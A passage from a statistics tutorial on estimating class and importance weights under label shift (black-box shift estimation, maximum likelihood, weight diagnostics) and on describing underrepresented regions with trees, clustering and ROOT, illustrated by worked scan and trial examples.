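This approximation is poor for rare classes, where an exact binomial interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is safer. If 3 of the 200 target scans show a second disease, the 95% interval for its target share is about 0.3% to 4.3%. With a source share of 0.5%, the estimated weight is again 3, but its interval is 0.6 to 8.6, so the disease might be overrepresented. Searching many classes also produces false alarms. If none of 100 classes has changed in share, about five of their 95% intervals will still exclude a weight of 1.

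These ratios correctly describe the class shares under any kind of shift. The label shift assumption, that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, is needed only to use the ratios as importance weights or to estimate them without target labels.

### Black-box shift estimation

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that collecting more unlabelled target data can't establish which labels go with which inputs unless an assumption such as label shift links the source and target populations.

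Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use label shift in this way. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the detector makes mistakes, but labelled source data show how often it makes each kind. Their method, black-box shift estimation, works backwards from the predictions to the class weights. Write ŷ for the predicted class and y for the true one:

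1. The prediction depends only on the input. If the inputs within each class are unchanged, so are the model's error rates within each class, and q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).
2. The rate of each prediction in the target is therefore q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the true classes.
3. Since q(y) = p(y) w(y), this equals Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y).
4. In matrix form, μ = Cw. The vector μ holds the predicted-class rates in the target, and w holds the class weights. C is the joint confusion matrix, which gives the share of source points with each combination of predicted and true class.
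5. Solving these equations gives w = C⁻¹μ.

Suppose that 90% of source scans are healthy and 10% show the disease. The model's recall, the share of a class that it labels correctly, is 95% for healthy scans and 80% for ill ones. The first two columns of numbers are the matrix C:

| Prediction | Healthy, source | Ill, source | All source scans | All target scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 85.5% | 2% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
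| Ill | 4.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

The equations are

0.855 w(healthy) + 0.02 w(ill) = 0.725

0.045 w(healthy) + 0.08 w(ill) = 0.275

and their solution is 0.78 for healthy and 3.0 for ill. Ill patients therefore make up 3.0 × 10% = 30% of the target. If the two recalls hold there, accuracy will fall from 93.5% on the source to 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 = 90.5%.

Dividing the predicted rates, 27.5% by 12.5%, would give a weight of only 2.2. Some scans the model labels ill are healthy, and their weights, which are below 1, pull down the average.

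The model does not need to be accurate or calibrated, but every target class must occur in the source and C must be invertible. The error rates should come from held-out data. Sampling error can make a weight negative, and Lipton and colleagues replace such weights with zero. In the example, the predicted-ill rate under label shift must lie between 5%, if everyone is healthy, and 80%, if everyone is ill. A rate well outside this range suggests that the label shift assumption has failed.

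### When the model confuses two classes

With two classes, the solution reduces to

share ill = (predicted-ill rate − false-positive rate) / (recall for ill − false-positive rate)

or (27.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 30%. The denominator determines how much errors grow. With 1,000 target scans, the predicted-ill rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.75 turns this into 1.9 points for the share ill. If both recalls were 55%, the denominator would be only 0.10 and the standard error would be 16 points. The same 1,000 scans would then say almost nothing about how common the disease is.

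With more classes, the matrix is close to singular when the model can barely tell some of them apart. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix might then amplify even slight errors in it. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the total squared error of the weights, which is proportional to

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n_s / n_s + k log n_t / n_t)

where k is the number of classes, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and σ measures how close C is to being singular. If two classes are indistinguishable, σ is zero and the method fails. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the source share of the rarest class. So even a very good model gives a weak guarantee when the source has few examples of some class, which is often the case for the classes this search is meant to find.

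Using predicted probabilities instead of single predicted classes may make C invertible. Merging two confused classes loses their separate weights but can keep the others usable. Another option is to shrink all the weights towards 1. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) describes a regularised method that estimates each weight's distance from 1, with a penalty on large distances, then multiplies the result by a chosen factor. Halving the distances in the example would turn a weight of 3.0 into 2.0. Shrinking makes the estimates more stable, but it also understates underrepresentation.

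*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) instead reports the uncertainty, without inverting the matrix. The method puts an exact interval around every entry of C and μ, then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest weight for each class consistent with all these intervals. With 10,000 held-out source scans and 1,000 target scans, the weight for ill patients would lie between about 2.2 and 3.9. With 95% confidence, the ranges for all classes contain the true weights at once, and this guarantee does not require large samples. An earlier method that carries intervals through the matrix inversion gives much wider ranges, which were typically almost 2,000 times as wide with 200 or more classes.

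### Maximum likelihood

Black-box shift estimation usually treats a scan with a 51% probability of disease the same as one with 99%. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities themselves to find the class shares that make the target inputs most likely. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a simple way to do this, and treated the confusion-matrix method as the existing standard. Their procedure starts from the source's class shares and repeats two steps:

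1. For each target point, multiply the predicted probability of each class by that class's current estimated weight, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
2. Average these adjusted probabilities over the target to get new class shares, and divide by the source shares to get new weights.

For example, once the weights reach 3.0 and 0.78, a scan's probability of disease rises from 40% to 72%. Running the procedure on only the two predicted classes in the example gives estimates of 19.3%, 25.3%, 28.0% and so on, approaching 30%, the same answer as before.

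*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains this agreement. Both methods match the target's predictions to a reweighted mixture of the source classes, and they perform about equally well when both use only the confusion matrix. With calibrated probabilities, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower in tests on synthetic data and images, with the largest advantage under severe shifts. This gain comes from the extra detail in the probabilities rather than from the likelihood formula.

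Maximum likelihood relies on the model's predicted probabilities, so they need to be accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, and without calibration maximum likelihood can do worse than the confusion matrix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that temperature scaling, a popular correction that adjusts overall confidence with a single number, often leaves some classes with probabilities that are too high on average. Adding a separate correction for each class made maximum likelihood better than both the confusion-matrix method and its regularised version. They also recommend taking the source shares from the model's average calibrated predictions instead of the label counts, because otherwise the procedure can report a shift between two identical populations. Saerens and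 colleagues had worried that the procedure might stop at a local optimum that was not the global one, but Alexandari and colleagues ruled this out by proving that the likelihood is concave.

The original experiments show how an imperfect model distorts the weights. Saerens and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on samples with different class shares. Both estimation methods underestimated the shift. When the true share of one class was 10%, maximum likelihood gave 14.7% and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. When it was 90%, they gave 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion matrix was probably off because its entries came from the training data, where a model's recalls are higher than on new data.

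*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method with less need for calibration. The method counts the most confident predictions first, then adds the remaining points in order of confidence, adjusting each one to the class shares found so far. It uses only the top class for each point, so the exact probabilities matter less. It beat maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. In these tests, as in most comparisons of such methods, the researchers created the shift by resampling classes, which guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds.

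### Continuous labels

If the label is a number, such as tumour volume, the weights form a curve w(y) instead of a short list. *Learning under Target Shift* derives an equation that connects this curve to the input weights of the previous section:

q(x)/p(x) = the average of w(y) over the labels that go with x in the source

The same relation explains the ratio of 2.2 in the scan example. Of the source scans that the model labels ill, 64% really are ill, so the ratio is 0.64 × 3.0 + 0.36 × 0.78 = 2.2.

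Recovering w(y) from these averages is an ill-posed problem, meaning a small error in the averages can cause a large error in the curve. If tumours of 10 and 11 millilitres look almost the same on a scan, their weights can't be estimated separately. The method therefore favours smooth curves. Its error shrinks at the best rate possible under its assumptions, which is the first such guarantee for a finite sample. But that rate can be slow. At a moderate level of smoothness, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A practical alternative is to sort the labels into a few broad bands and treat each band as a class, as long as the mix of labels within each band has not changed much.

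*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2026) studies what happens when such weights are used to train a regression model. Even if the weights are known exactly, a largest weight of W has roughly the effect of dividing the sample size by W, and no other method can avoid this in general. Wrong weights are worse because they bias the model, and more training data does not correct the bias.

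### When the inputs within a class change

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives disease prevalence as a typical case. It describes covariate shift as more likely when opinions are estimated from training data collected in a different part of the population. If some unrecorded factor affects both inputs and labels, neither the label shift nor the covariate shift assumption holds.

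Suppose the target hospital still has 10% ill patients, but its new scanner makes more healthy scans look ill. Recall for healthy scans falls from 95% to 78.3%, and the predicted-ill rate rises to 0.90 × 21.7 + 0.10 × 80 = 27.5%. This rate is the same as before, so black-box shift estimation gives the same weights of 0.78 and 3.0 and the same predicted accuracy of 90.5%, but true accuracy is 78.5%. An analyst who trusted the weights would collect more scans of ill patients, but the model needs healthy scans from the new scanner.

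The method can also miss a class that is badly underrepresented. If 30% of target patients are ill but recall for them drops to 30%, the predicted-ill rate stays at 12.5% and both estimated weights are 1.

Solving the equations won't reveal either mistake, because there are only as many equations as unknown weights. Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses more of the data, which is to weight the source points by class and test whether their inputs, or features computed from those inputs, then match the target's. In the scanner example, the two would not match. Lipton and colleagues also recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold, but using it that way to find underrepresented classes is risky without this check.

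More data can make a wrong estimate look more certain. Li and colleagues tested their method on street images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. They used the weights to build sets of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Even with the true class weights, the sets contained it less often than that, which suggests that the images within classes had changed too. Allowing for uncertainty in the weights raised the rate above 90%, but this margin shrinks as the samples grow and the intervals around the weights narrow.

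Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the labels and a few features to change together, as long as the distribution of the other features given those labels and features stays the same. In one of their examples, a model predicts which customers will leave, and the rate of leaving has risen in some US states and fallen in others. If it rose from 10% to 15% in one state and fell from 10% to 5% in another of equal size, the overall weight for customers who leave would be 1, even though the weights in the two states would be 1.5 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can identify such a shift if the other features differ enough between classes. Their assumption still excludes many changes, and target labels are the only sure way to detect those.

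A small labelled sample is often enough to tell the explanations apart. In the scanner example, about 20 of 200 random target scans would come from ill patients if only the scanner had changed, and about 60 if the disease had become more common.

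## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

An analyst can find many faulty weights without target labels by checking balance, effective sample size, extreme weights, stability and overlap. Overlap matters most in a search for underrepresented regions, because a region missing from the source has no weights to inspect.

### Balance

Correct weights make the source look like the target, so weighted source averages should match target averages. In the three-region example, region C makes up 5% of the source, 30% of the weighted source and 30% of the target. To compare variables measured in different units, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, which describes a Python package for correcting unrepresentative samples, use the standardised mean difference:

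|source average − target average| / target standard deviation

For membership of region C, weighting reduces this difference from 0.55 to 0. *proxymate* treats a value below 0.1 as negligible.

The check fails when a variable still differs noticeably after weighting. The estimator may be too simple, or a penalty or cap may be holding the weights too close to 1. If weighting makes the difference larger, the ratio may be inverted. It is best to check each variable separately, since an average over fifty can hide a large difference in one.

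However, matching averages is a weak test, because a population of 50-year-olds has the same average age as one split evenly between 20- and 80-year-olds. *proxymate* therefore also measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of each variable, which would reveal the difference.

Neither measure detects a missing combination of variables. Suppose the target has equal numbers of young men, old men, young women and old women, and the source has no old women. If the weights make the source half old men and half young women, it matches the target exactly on age and sex. Checking combinations of variables would expose the problem. Training a new classifier to tell the weighted source from the target might also expose it, since the classifier should do no better than chance if the weights are right.

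### Effective sample size

Weights can achieve balance by relying on very few points, which makes any weighted average imprecise. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of points if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single point has all the weight. In the example, the weights sum to 9,000 and their squares to about 21,500, so it is 9,000² / 21,500, or about 3,770. The 450 points in region C account for three quarters of the sum of squares.

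Sarig and colleagues note that this formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. This assumption is often false for a model's errors. In the example, the model performs worst in region C, where the weights are largest. With 9,000 held-out labelled points, the weighted error rate would have a standard error of 0.72 percentage points, about the same as with 2,300 equally weighted points. The effective sample size is useful as a quick warning, but a confidence interval should be calculated from the weighted errors themselves.

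There is no universal cut-off for effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 100 and an error rate of 14%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which may be enough to detect a large accuracy gap but not a small one.

A sample can pass the balance check and still have too low an effective sample size, as in a case that *proxymate* describes. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform and labelled each as a scam or not. The labelled accounts came from a review queue that contained too much flagged content. Their averages were within bounds, but the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was too low. Weighting cut the estimated share of scams about tenfold, from 31.9% to 3.0%, and this correction depended on a small part of the sample. Meta altered both percentages somewhat for confidentiality.

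Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a limit on how far weighted prediction sets can miss their stated reliability, which shows why both checks are necessary. One part of the limit grows with the remaining mismatch between the weighted source and the target, and another shrinks as the square root of the effective sample size grows.

Weights can have a high effective sample size and still be useless. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one ad-ranking system to predict how well other systems would perform. Its domain classifier normally uses features of both the user and the ad. Without the ad features, it could no longer tell the systems apart and gave every record the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the records, although the systems were as different as before.

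### Extreme weights and clipping

The largest weight and the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, show how uneven the weights are. In the example these are 6 and 1.18. The CV carries the same information as the effective sample size, which equals n / (1 + CV²). The largest weights are more useful because they identify particular data points. If a handful of points have weights in the hundreds, an analyst should look at them, because they may come from a badly underrepresented region or be corrupted files or data-entry errors.

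However, the largest weight in a sample can be modest only because the sample missed the inputs with large weights. *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) uses an example in which both populations are bell curves and the source mean is one target standard deviation below the target mean. If the curves are equally wide, the true weights give an effective sample size of about 37% of the source. If the source is 0.8 times as wide as the target, this falls to about 2%, and below about 0.71 the variance of the weights is infinite. At a width of 0.7, fewer than 1% of source points have a weight above 10, but inputs with such weights make up a quarter of the target. A sample of 100 source points has a 45% chance of containing none of these inputs, in which case its largest weight would be at most 10.

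Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. This table shows its effect on the three-region example, with the clipped weights rescaled to average 1:

| Limit | Effective sample size | Region C's share of weighted source | Standardised difference for C | Reweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,770 | 30% | 0 | 86% |
| 4 | 5,250 | 22% | 0.17 | 87.8% |
| 2 | 7,300 | 12.5% | 0.38 | 90% |
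| 1 | 8,340 | 7% | 0.50 | 91.4% |

Clipping the weights makes the estimate more precise but pulls it back towards source accuracy, which is 92.5%. Even with a limit of 4, the weights fail the balance check. How much clipping distorts the estimate depends on how many weights exceed the limit. In simulations by Malmir and colleagues, limits of 10, 20 and 100 gave almost the same errors as each other at every level of overlap. A limit of 1 did little better than no weighting when overlap was low, and was best only when the populations were very similar.

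Kouw and colleagues propose a correction that avoids the bias of clipping. True weights average 1 over the source, so if the weights in a sample happen to average more than 1, the weighted error is probably too high as well. Their method subtracts a multiple of the excess from that error. In simulations, they used weighted errors to choose a model's settings. In the tenth of datasets with the most variable weights, ordinary weighting led to much worse settings than usual, while the corrected version did not. But the correction assumes that the source covers the whole target, since otherwise the true weights average less than 1.

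For finding underrepresented regions, it is better to keep the unclipped weights and clip only when estimating an average.

### Stability across refits and estimators

A weight is an estimate, and another sample would give a different one. A bootstrap measures this variation by drawing new source and target samples with replacement from the existing ones, refitting the estimator, and repeating a few hundred times. In the example, region C's weight of 6 has a standard error of about 0.4. With a fiftieth of the data, leaving 9 source and 6 target points in C, the standard error would be about 2.8, and many refits would not show the region as badly underrepresented. Sarig and colleagues point out that the usual standard error of a weighted average omits this uncertainty because it treats the weights as known.

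Individual weights often vary between refits even when a region's average weight is steady. That is acceptable here because the finding is about regions. The ranking of regions should also be stable. Malmir and colleagues found an unstable ranking when they compared five ad-ranking systems on real traffic. The top two systems swapped places in 24 of 50 random subsamples, so the team recommended a live experiment to choose between them.

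Resampling can't reveal an error common to every resample. *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Photometric Galaxy Samples II* (Cunha, Lima and colleagues, 2008), which extends the neighbour-counting method for galaxies, gives the example of spectra that fail more often for one type of galaxy. If that type has unusual redshifts for its brightness and colour, every bootstrap sample is biased in the same way.

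A second estimator can expose errors caused by the first one's method. Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared several estimators on the same molecular embeddings. On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, unweighted prediction sets missed their stated reliability by 18.5 percentage points on average. Weights from a logistic domain classifier were worse than using no weights, increasing the error to 29.7 points, while kernel mean matching reduced it to 8.7. Agreement between two estimators is reassuring, but neither can detect a difference in a variable missing from its inputs.

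### Target regions with no source points

An estimator can produce sensible weights for every source point even when a large part of the target has no source points. Suppose again that region C is missing from the source, so that the true weights of A and B, 0.53 and 1.2, average only 0.7. Most software rescales weights to average 1, which changes them to 0.76 and 1.71 and removes the evidence that a region is missing. The weights now look better than they did when the source contained C, the most underrepresented region, because the largest weight is below 2 and the effective sample size is about 85% of the source instead of 42%.

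An analyst should therefore record the average weight before rescaling. An average well below 1 is a warning of a gap, though poor calibration can also lower the average. This check doesn't work with kernel mean matching or KLIEP because they force the average to be at or near 1. The balance check may catch the gap, but it can miss combinations such as the old women in the earlier example. The coverage check in *proxymate* doesn't help because it only divides the number of labelled points by the size of the population, so a huge sample with no old women would score well.

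The remedy is to count the target points that have no similar source points nearby. Cunha and colleagues did this with the balls they had already drawn to estimate the weights, using about five source neighbours per ball. A target galaxy that falls in none of the balls is outside the region the source covers.

They applied the test to a simulated catalogue and to real data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). Plots of one brightness and two colours suggested that the source covered the target in both datasets. But in the simulated catalogue, about 43% of the target galaxies were not inside any ball. In the SDSS data, the figure was about 2% for galaxies brighter than magnitude 22 in the red "r" filter. The size of the source does not explain the difference, since both datasets had more than 600,000 measurements of source galaxies.

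Cunha and colleagues also used the simulation to check the weights against known redshifts. They used weighted source galaxies to estimate how far off a neural network's redshift predictions would be in the target. These estimates were closer to the truth than unweighted ones, and very accurate for the target galaxies that passed the test.

This count can miss gaps, because a source point in a sparse area has a large ball that may include dissimilar target points. A stricter test measures the distance from each target point to its nearest source point. The analyst can set a distance limit that only 1% of held-out source points exceed. If 30% of target points exceed it, the source probably doesn't cover part of the target. As with neighbour counting, the variables need comparable scales.

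A domain classifier can also score how well the training data supports each target point. Malmir and colleagues trained one to distinguish an old ad-ranking system's records from those of several new systems. They counted a new record as poorly supported if the classifier gave it less than a 10% chance of coming from the old system. Averaged over simulations, 43% of new records were poorly supported when the effective sample size was low (below 40% of the sample), 25% when it was moderate, and still 12% when it was high (at least 70%).

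These shares are approximate, because the classifier's estimate of the poorly supported share was off by 16 percentage points on average, even with every feature available. The threshold marks regions where source data is scarce, but not necessarily absent. When the two samples are the same size, a 10% chance of coming from the source corresponds to a weight of 9, so Region C's weight of 6 would not reach the threshold.

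The version of kernel mean matching that leaves out some target points can't be used to measure the size of the gap, because Laghuvarapu and colleagues decided in advance to keep about half of the target points. The points it leaves out under several different settings are the most likely to lie in a missing region.

### When a classifier separates the samples perfectly

Image and text embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, and a classifier can easily separate two samples in that many dimensions. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) proves that, under broad conditions in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate a random point from more than 800,000 others with 99% probability. A linear classifier can usually separate two groups totaling 500 patients, each described by 768 numbers, even if the groups were assigned at random.

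Perfect separation of the training points therefore doesn't show that the samples differ. A classifier trained on the coin-toss groups would be right only about half the time on held-out points. If the classifier trained on the actual samples is right on nearly all held-out points, the samples do differ, though perhaps only in file format.

In either case, the weights on source points contain almost no information. Suppose the classifier gives half of the source points a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the target and the other half a two-in-a-million chance. No realistic sample could confirm this difference, which depends mostly on the classifier's settings. Yet rescaling turns these chances into weights of 0.67 and 1.33, with an effective sample size of 90%. The average before rescaling would reveal the problem because it is close to zero.

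When the populations really are far apart, the problem is the density chasm described earlier. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains it with two distant bell curves. A classifier needs some points from each curve on the other's side to learn their ratio, but an ordinary sample may contain no such points.

To check for this, *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting a histogram of the logarithm of the estimated ratio for each population. In the three-region example, both histograms would have bars at the same three values, with different heights. If the histograms don't overlap, the populations share little support, at least on the variables compared.

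Reducing the number of dimensions can restore some overlap. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used a classifier to estimate a bell-shaped density by comparing it with uniformly scattered points. This worked up to about eight dimensions, beyond which hardly any uniform points lay near the bell curve's points. Two real datasets may overlap much more than these distributions did, so eight is not a general limit. When Laghuvarapu and colleagues estimated the two densities separately, going from 64 dimensions to 8 improved the overall reliability of prediction sets on all five of their datasets. On one measuring toxicity, the average error fell from 32.3 to 10.3 percentage points.

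Reducing the number of dimensions may discard a difference that matters. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, but a rare region may differ from the rest in some other direction. Removing dimensions can only make the true weights more even, so a higher effective sample size is not evidence that the reduction was harmless. In the earlier example with two scanner types, leaving out the scanner type raises the effective sample size from about 760 to 3,770, but makes the accuracy estimate about ten points too high.

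A sensible approach is to try several numbers of dimensions, always keep variables known to affect the labels, and repeat the balance check on the variables left out. If the samples stay separate on every set of variables relevant to the task, the analyst should discard the weights and study the unsupported target points instead.

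## Describing the underrepresented regions

To decide what data to collect, an analyst needs not only the weights but also a description of the underrepresented region, such as "patients over 40 with few recorded visits", and the region's share of each population. The procedures below find such descriptions in different ways, but the weight to report is always the region's target share divided by its source share.

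### Tabulating who carries the high weights

The simplest procedure is to sort the source points by weight and compare the highest-weighted ones with the whole sample. *Representative dietary behavior patterns and associations with cardiometabolic outcomes in Puerto Rico* does this for a health study of 1,550 adults. After Hurricane Maria and a recession, household information was often wrong and many people declined to take part, so the researchers recruited mostly through clinics, health fairs, unions and social media instead of by random sampling. They estimated weights by comparing the participants' age, sex, education, income and ethnicity with those of 77,907 people in a census survey.

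This table shows some of their results, with a last column that divides each group's population share by its sample share:

| Group | Study sample | Highest-weighted tenth | Population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25.5% | 79.5% | 47.7% | 1.9 |
| Did not finish high school | 3.6% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 2.5 |
| High school only | 19.9% | 46.8% | 34.7% | 1.7 |
| Graduate education | 23.0% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.4 |
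| Household income above $20,000 | 47.7% | 73.7% | 62.3% | 1.3 |
| Current smokers | 11.0% | 14.8% | 12.6% | 1.1 |

The highest-weighted tenth is a good place to look for underrepresented groups, but it doesn't rank them. Most people in it are men, yet people who did not finish high school have a higher weight. They make up only 12.2% of the top tenth because the study has so few of them.

The population shares in the table come from the weights. The researchers checked the shares for sex, education and income against the census survey and found that they agreed closely. Smoking was not among the five variables compared, so its weight of 1.1 is right only if those variables account for any difference in smoking between the participants and the population.

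A table with one variable per row also fails to show how the variables combine. In the top tenth, 79.5% are men and 59% have no education beyond high school, so the share who are men with no education beyond high school could be anywhere from 38.5% to 59%. An analyst can cross-tabulate two variables to find the exact share, but ten variables make 45 pairs, and many cells will be nearly empty.

### Fitting a shallow tree to the log weight

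A decision tree searches for combinations automatically. It divides the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, choosing each question to make the values within each group as similar as possible. The final groups are called leaves. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the estimated weight of each target point.
2. Fit a tree with two or three levels of questions to these values.
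3. Count the source and target points in each leaf, and divide the shares to get the leaf's weight.

Suppose the points in the three-region example are patient records. Region A contains patients aged 40 or under, B contains older patients with at least three recorded visits, and C contains older patients with fewer visits. If a tree first splits on age, the weight is 0.57 for the younger patients and 2 for the older ones, who make up 30% of the source and 60% of the target. This split removes about 60% of the variance in the log weights. Splitting the older patients by number of visits removes the rest and gives leaves with weights of 1.2 for B and 6 for C. The analyst can then describe the underrepresented region as patients over 40 with fewer than three recorded visits.

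Taking logarithms of the weights prevents a few enormous ones from determining every split. Fitting the tree to target points makes it concentrate on the cases that the model will receive most often. The tree can use different variables from the weight estimator. If the weights come from image embeddings, for example, the tree can split on variables that people understand, such as camera type or patient age. Target points with no source neighbours have unreliable weights, so a separate tree that predicts which points lack neighbours describes them better.

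Points in the same leaf can still have very different weights. In the earlier example with two scanners, region C has a weight of 6, but the typical target point in it comes from the new scanner and has a weight of 45. The geometric mean of the target points' weights in C is 24, four times the weight of the leaf. With accurate weights, these two figures are equal only if every point in the leaf has the same weight. A large difference means that the leaf needs another split, perhaps on a variable that the tree did not have.

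### Clustering embeddings

Images and text often lack metadata that a tree could split on. An analyst can instead pool the source and target embeddings, cluster them with an algorithm such as k-means, and compute one ratio per cluster. Looking at examples from a high-weight cluster may suggest a description, such as "X-rays of patients lying down".

It is important to cluster the source and target samples together so that target images of a kind the source lacks can form their own cluster. If the clusters come from the source alone, those images will join whichever cluster is nearest. If a pooled cluster contains none of the 9,000 source points and 30 of the 1,000 target points, dividing the target share by the source share gives an infinite weight, but exact binomial intervals for the two shares imply a weight of at least about 50. Reporting the two counts is clearer.

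The description needs testing, because people can see a theme in a cluster that only some of its members share. One test is to have someone apply the written description to new images, without knowing which sample each came from, and then recompute the ratio for the images that fit. If the cluster has a weight of 8 but the images that fit the description have a weight of 2, the description misses what makes the cluster unusual. Clusters can also reflect image resolution or another property of the file instead of the subject.

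### Reading the domain classifier's feature importance

A domain classifier can show which variables distinguish the source from the target. A common measure, permutation importance, shuffles one variable among the held-out points and records how much worse the classifier's predictions become. This is a quick way to catch variables, such as file format or patient number, that should not be in the comparison.

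Feature importance identifies variables rather than regions, so a high importance for age does not show whether the source lacks old patients, young patients or both. Importance can also be misleadingly low. If the data include both age and year of birth, shuffling either one may barely reduce the classifier's performance because the classifier can use the other. A variable that marks a small region will also have low importance, even if the region's weight is high, because the variable affects few of the classifier's predictions. Importance is therefore most useful for choosing which variables to tabulate or include in a decision tree.

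### ROOT

The procedures so far search for high weights. ROOT, the Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees, instead searches for the groups that make an estimate imprecise. Parikh, Ross and colleagues developed it for clinical trials in *Who Are We Missing?* (2024), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 2025. The source is a trial, and the target is the wider patient population. Researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect in the target by weighting the trial's participants.

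A rare group matters most here if its outcomes are also hard to predict from other groups. Parikh and colleagues cite emergency contraception trials, which often included few women with a high body mass index (BMI), although obese women had more than three times the pregnancy risk of women with a normal BMI.

ROOT divides patients into those to keep and those to drop. Let k(x) be 1 for patients it keeps and 0 for those it drops. In the notation used here, ROOT chooses k to minimise the variance of the estimated effect, which is proportional to

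E_P[k(x) × w(x)² × α²(x)] / (E_P[k(x)])²

where w(x) is the importance weight and α²(x) is larger for patients whose outcomes are noisier or larger in size. Dropping a group with a high weight removes a large term from the top of the fraction. But it also makes the bottom smaller, which raises the variance, so dropping too many patients is counterproductive.

An ordinary decision tree can't solve this problem, because it treats each branch separately. Here, whether to drop one group depends on which others remain. ROOT therefore builds trees partly at random:

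1. At each branch, it randomly picks a variable to split on or stops. Stopping is relatively likely, which keeps the trees small.
2. If it splits, it divides the patients at the variable's midpoint and tries every combination of keeping and dropping the two halves. It accepts the best one if the variance for the whole dataset does not rise.
3. If it stops, it usually makes the better choice for that leaf, but sometimes chooses at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.
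4. It repeats this to grow about 5,000 trees, and selects the 5 to 15 with the lowest variance.
5. These trees vote on each patient, and a single small tree summarises the result.

The selected trees are nearly equally good but may describe the dropped patients differently. The name "Rashomon set" comes from a Japanese film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In one simulation with 100 variables, people were much less likely to join the trial if two of the variables were both above one half. ROOT identified this group, and dropping it reduced the standard error from 0.91 to 0.32. In another simulation, all 100 variables affected participation and the treatment effect. No small tree could describe the underrepresented people, and a simple linear rule gave a more precise estimate than ROOT.

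Parikh and colleagues then applied ROOT to START, a trial that compared two medications for opioid use disorder, methadone and buprenorphine. Such medications generally appear more effective in trials than in ordinary practice, and the team suspected that differences between the patients explain part of the gap. The target population was the patients in TEDS-A, a national dataset on addiction treatment, whose treatment plans included these medications. The outcome was relapse within 24 weeks. ROOT described the underrepresented patients with a shallow tree. Removing them made the estimated difference between the medications significantly more precise, but that estimate applies only to the remaining patients.

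The target data also affect what "underrepresented" means in this comparison. As *Trends in the Use of Naltrexone for Addiction Treatment* explains, TEDS-A counts admissions, not people, and has no identifiers to link repeat admissions. If 100 patients are admitted three times each and 300 are admitted once, the first group is 25% of the patients but 50% of the admissions. A trial in which the first group made up 25% of participants would appear to underrepresent it by half.

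### When ROOT's groups do not have high weights

ROOT can drop a group that doesn't have a high importance weight. *Generalizability Path Example*, a guide to the ROOT software, uses simulated data on a diabetes treatment, with 2,000 people in the trial and 8,000 in the target. The final tree drops Black participants, then people aged 45 or over, then people on a diet programme. It keeps 63.2% of the trial, and the standard error falls from 0.43 to 0.36.

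The software labels three groups "under-represented". Black people make up 17.2% of the trial and 31.5% of the target, a weight of 1.8. But people aged 45 or over make up 15.4% of the trial and 15.3% of the target, and people on a diet programme make up 9.6% and 9.9%, so both groups have weights of almost exactly 1. Women have a weight of 1.2, but the tree does not mention them. An analyst who used the labels to decide which groups to recruit in larger proportions would be wrong about two of the three labelled groups.

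Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, make this definition explicit in TRACE, a successor to ROOT. They call a group underrepresented if the trial can't support a precise estimate for it. A rare group whose outcomes are almost certain doesn't count, because a few participants are enough for a precise estimate. TRACE also distinguishes groups that were rare at the start from groups that shrank because people dropped out. In a study of a US job-training programme, the estimated effect on employment was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10.5 to 15.9. Restricting the target population to reliably represented groups narrowed the interval by 60%.

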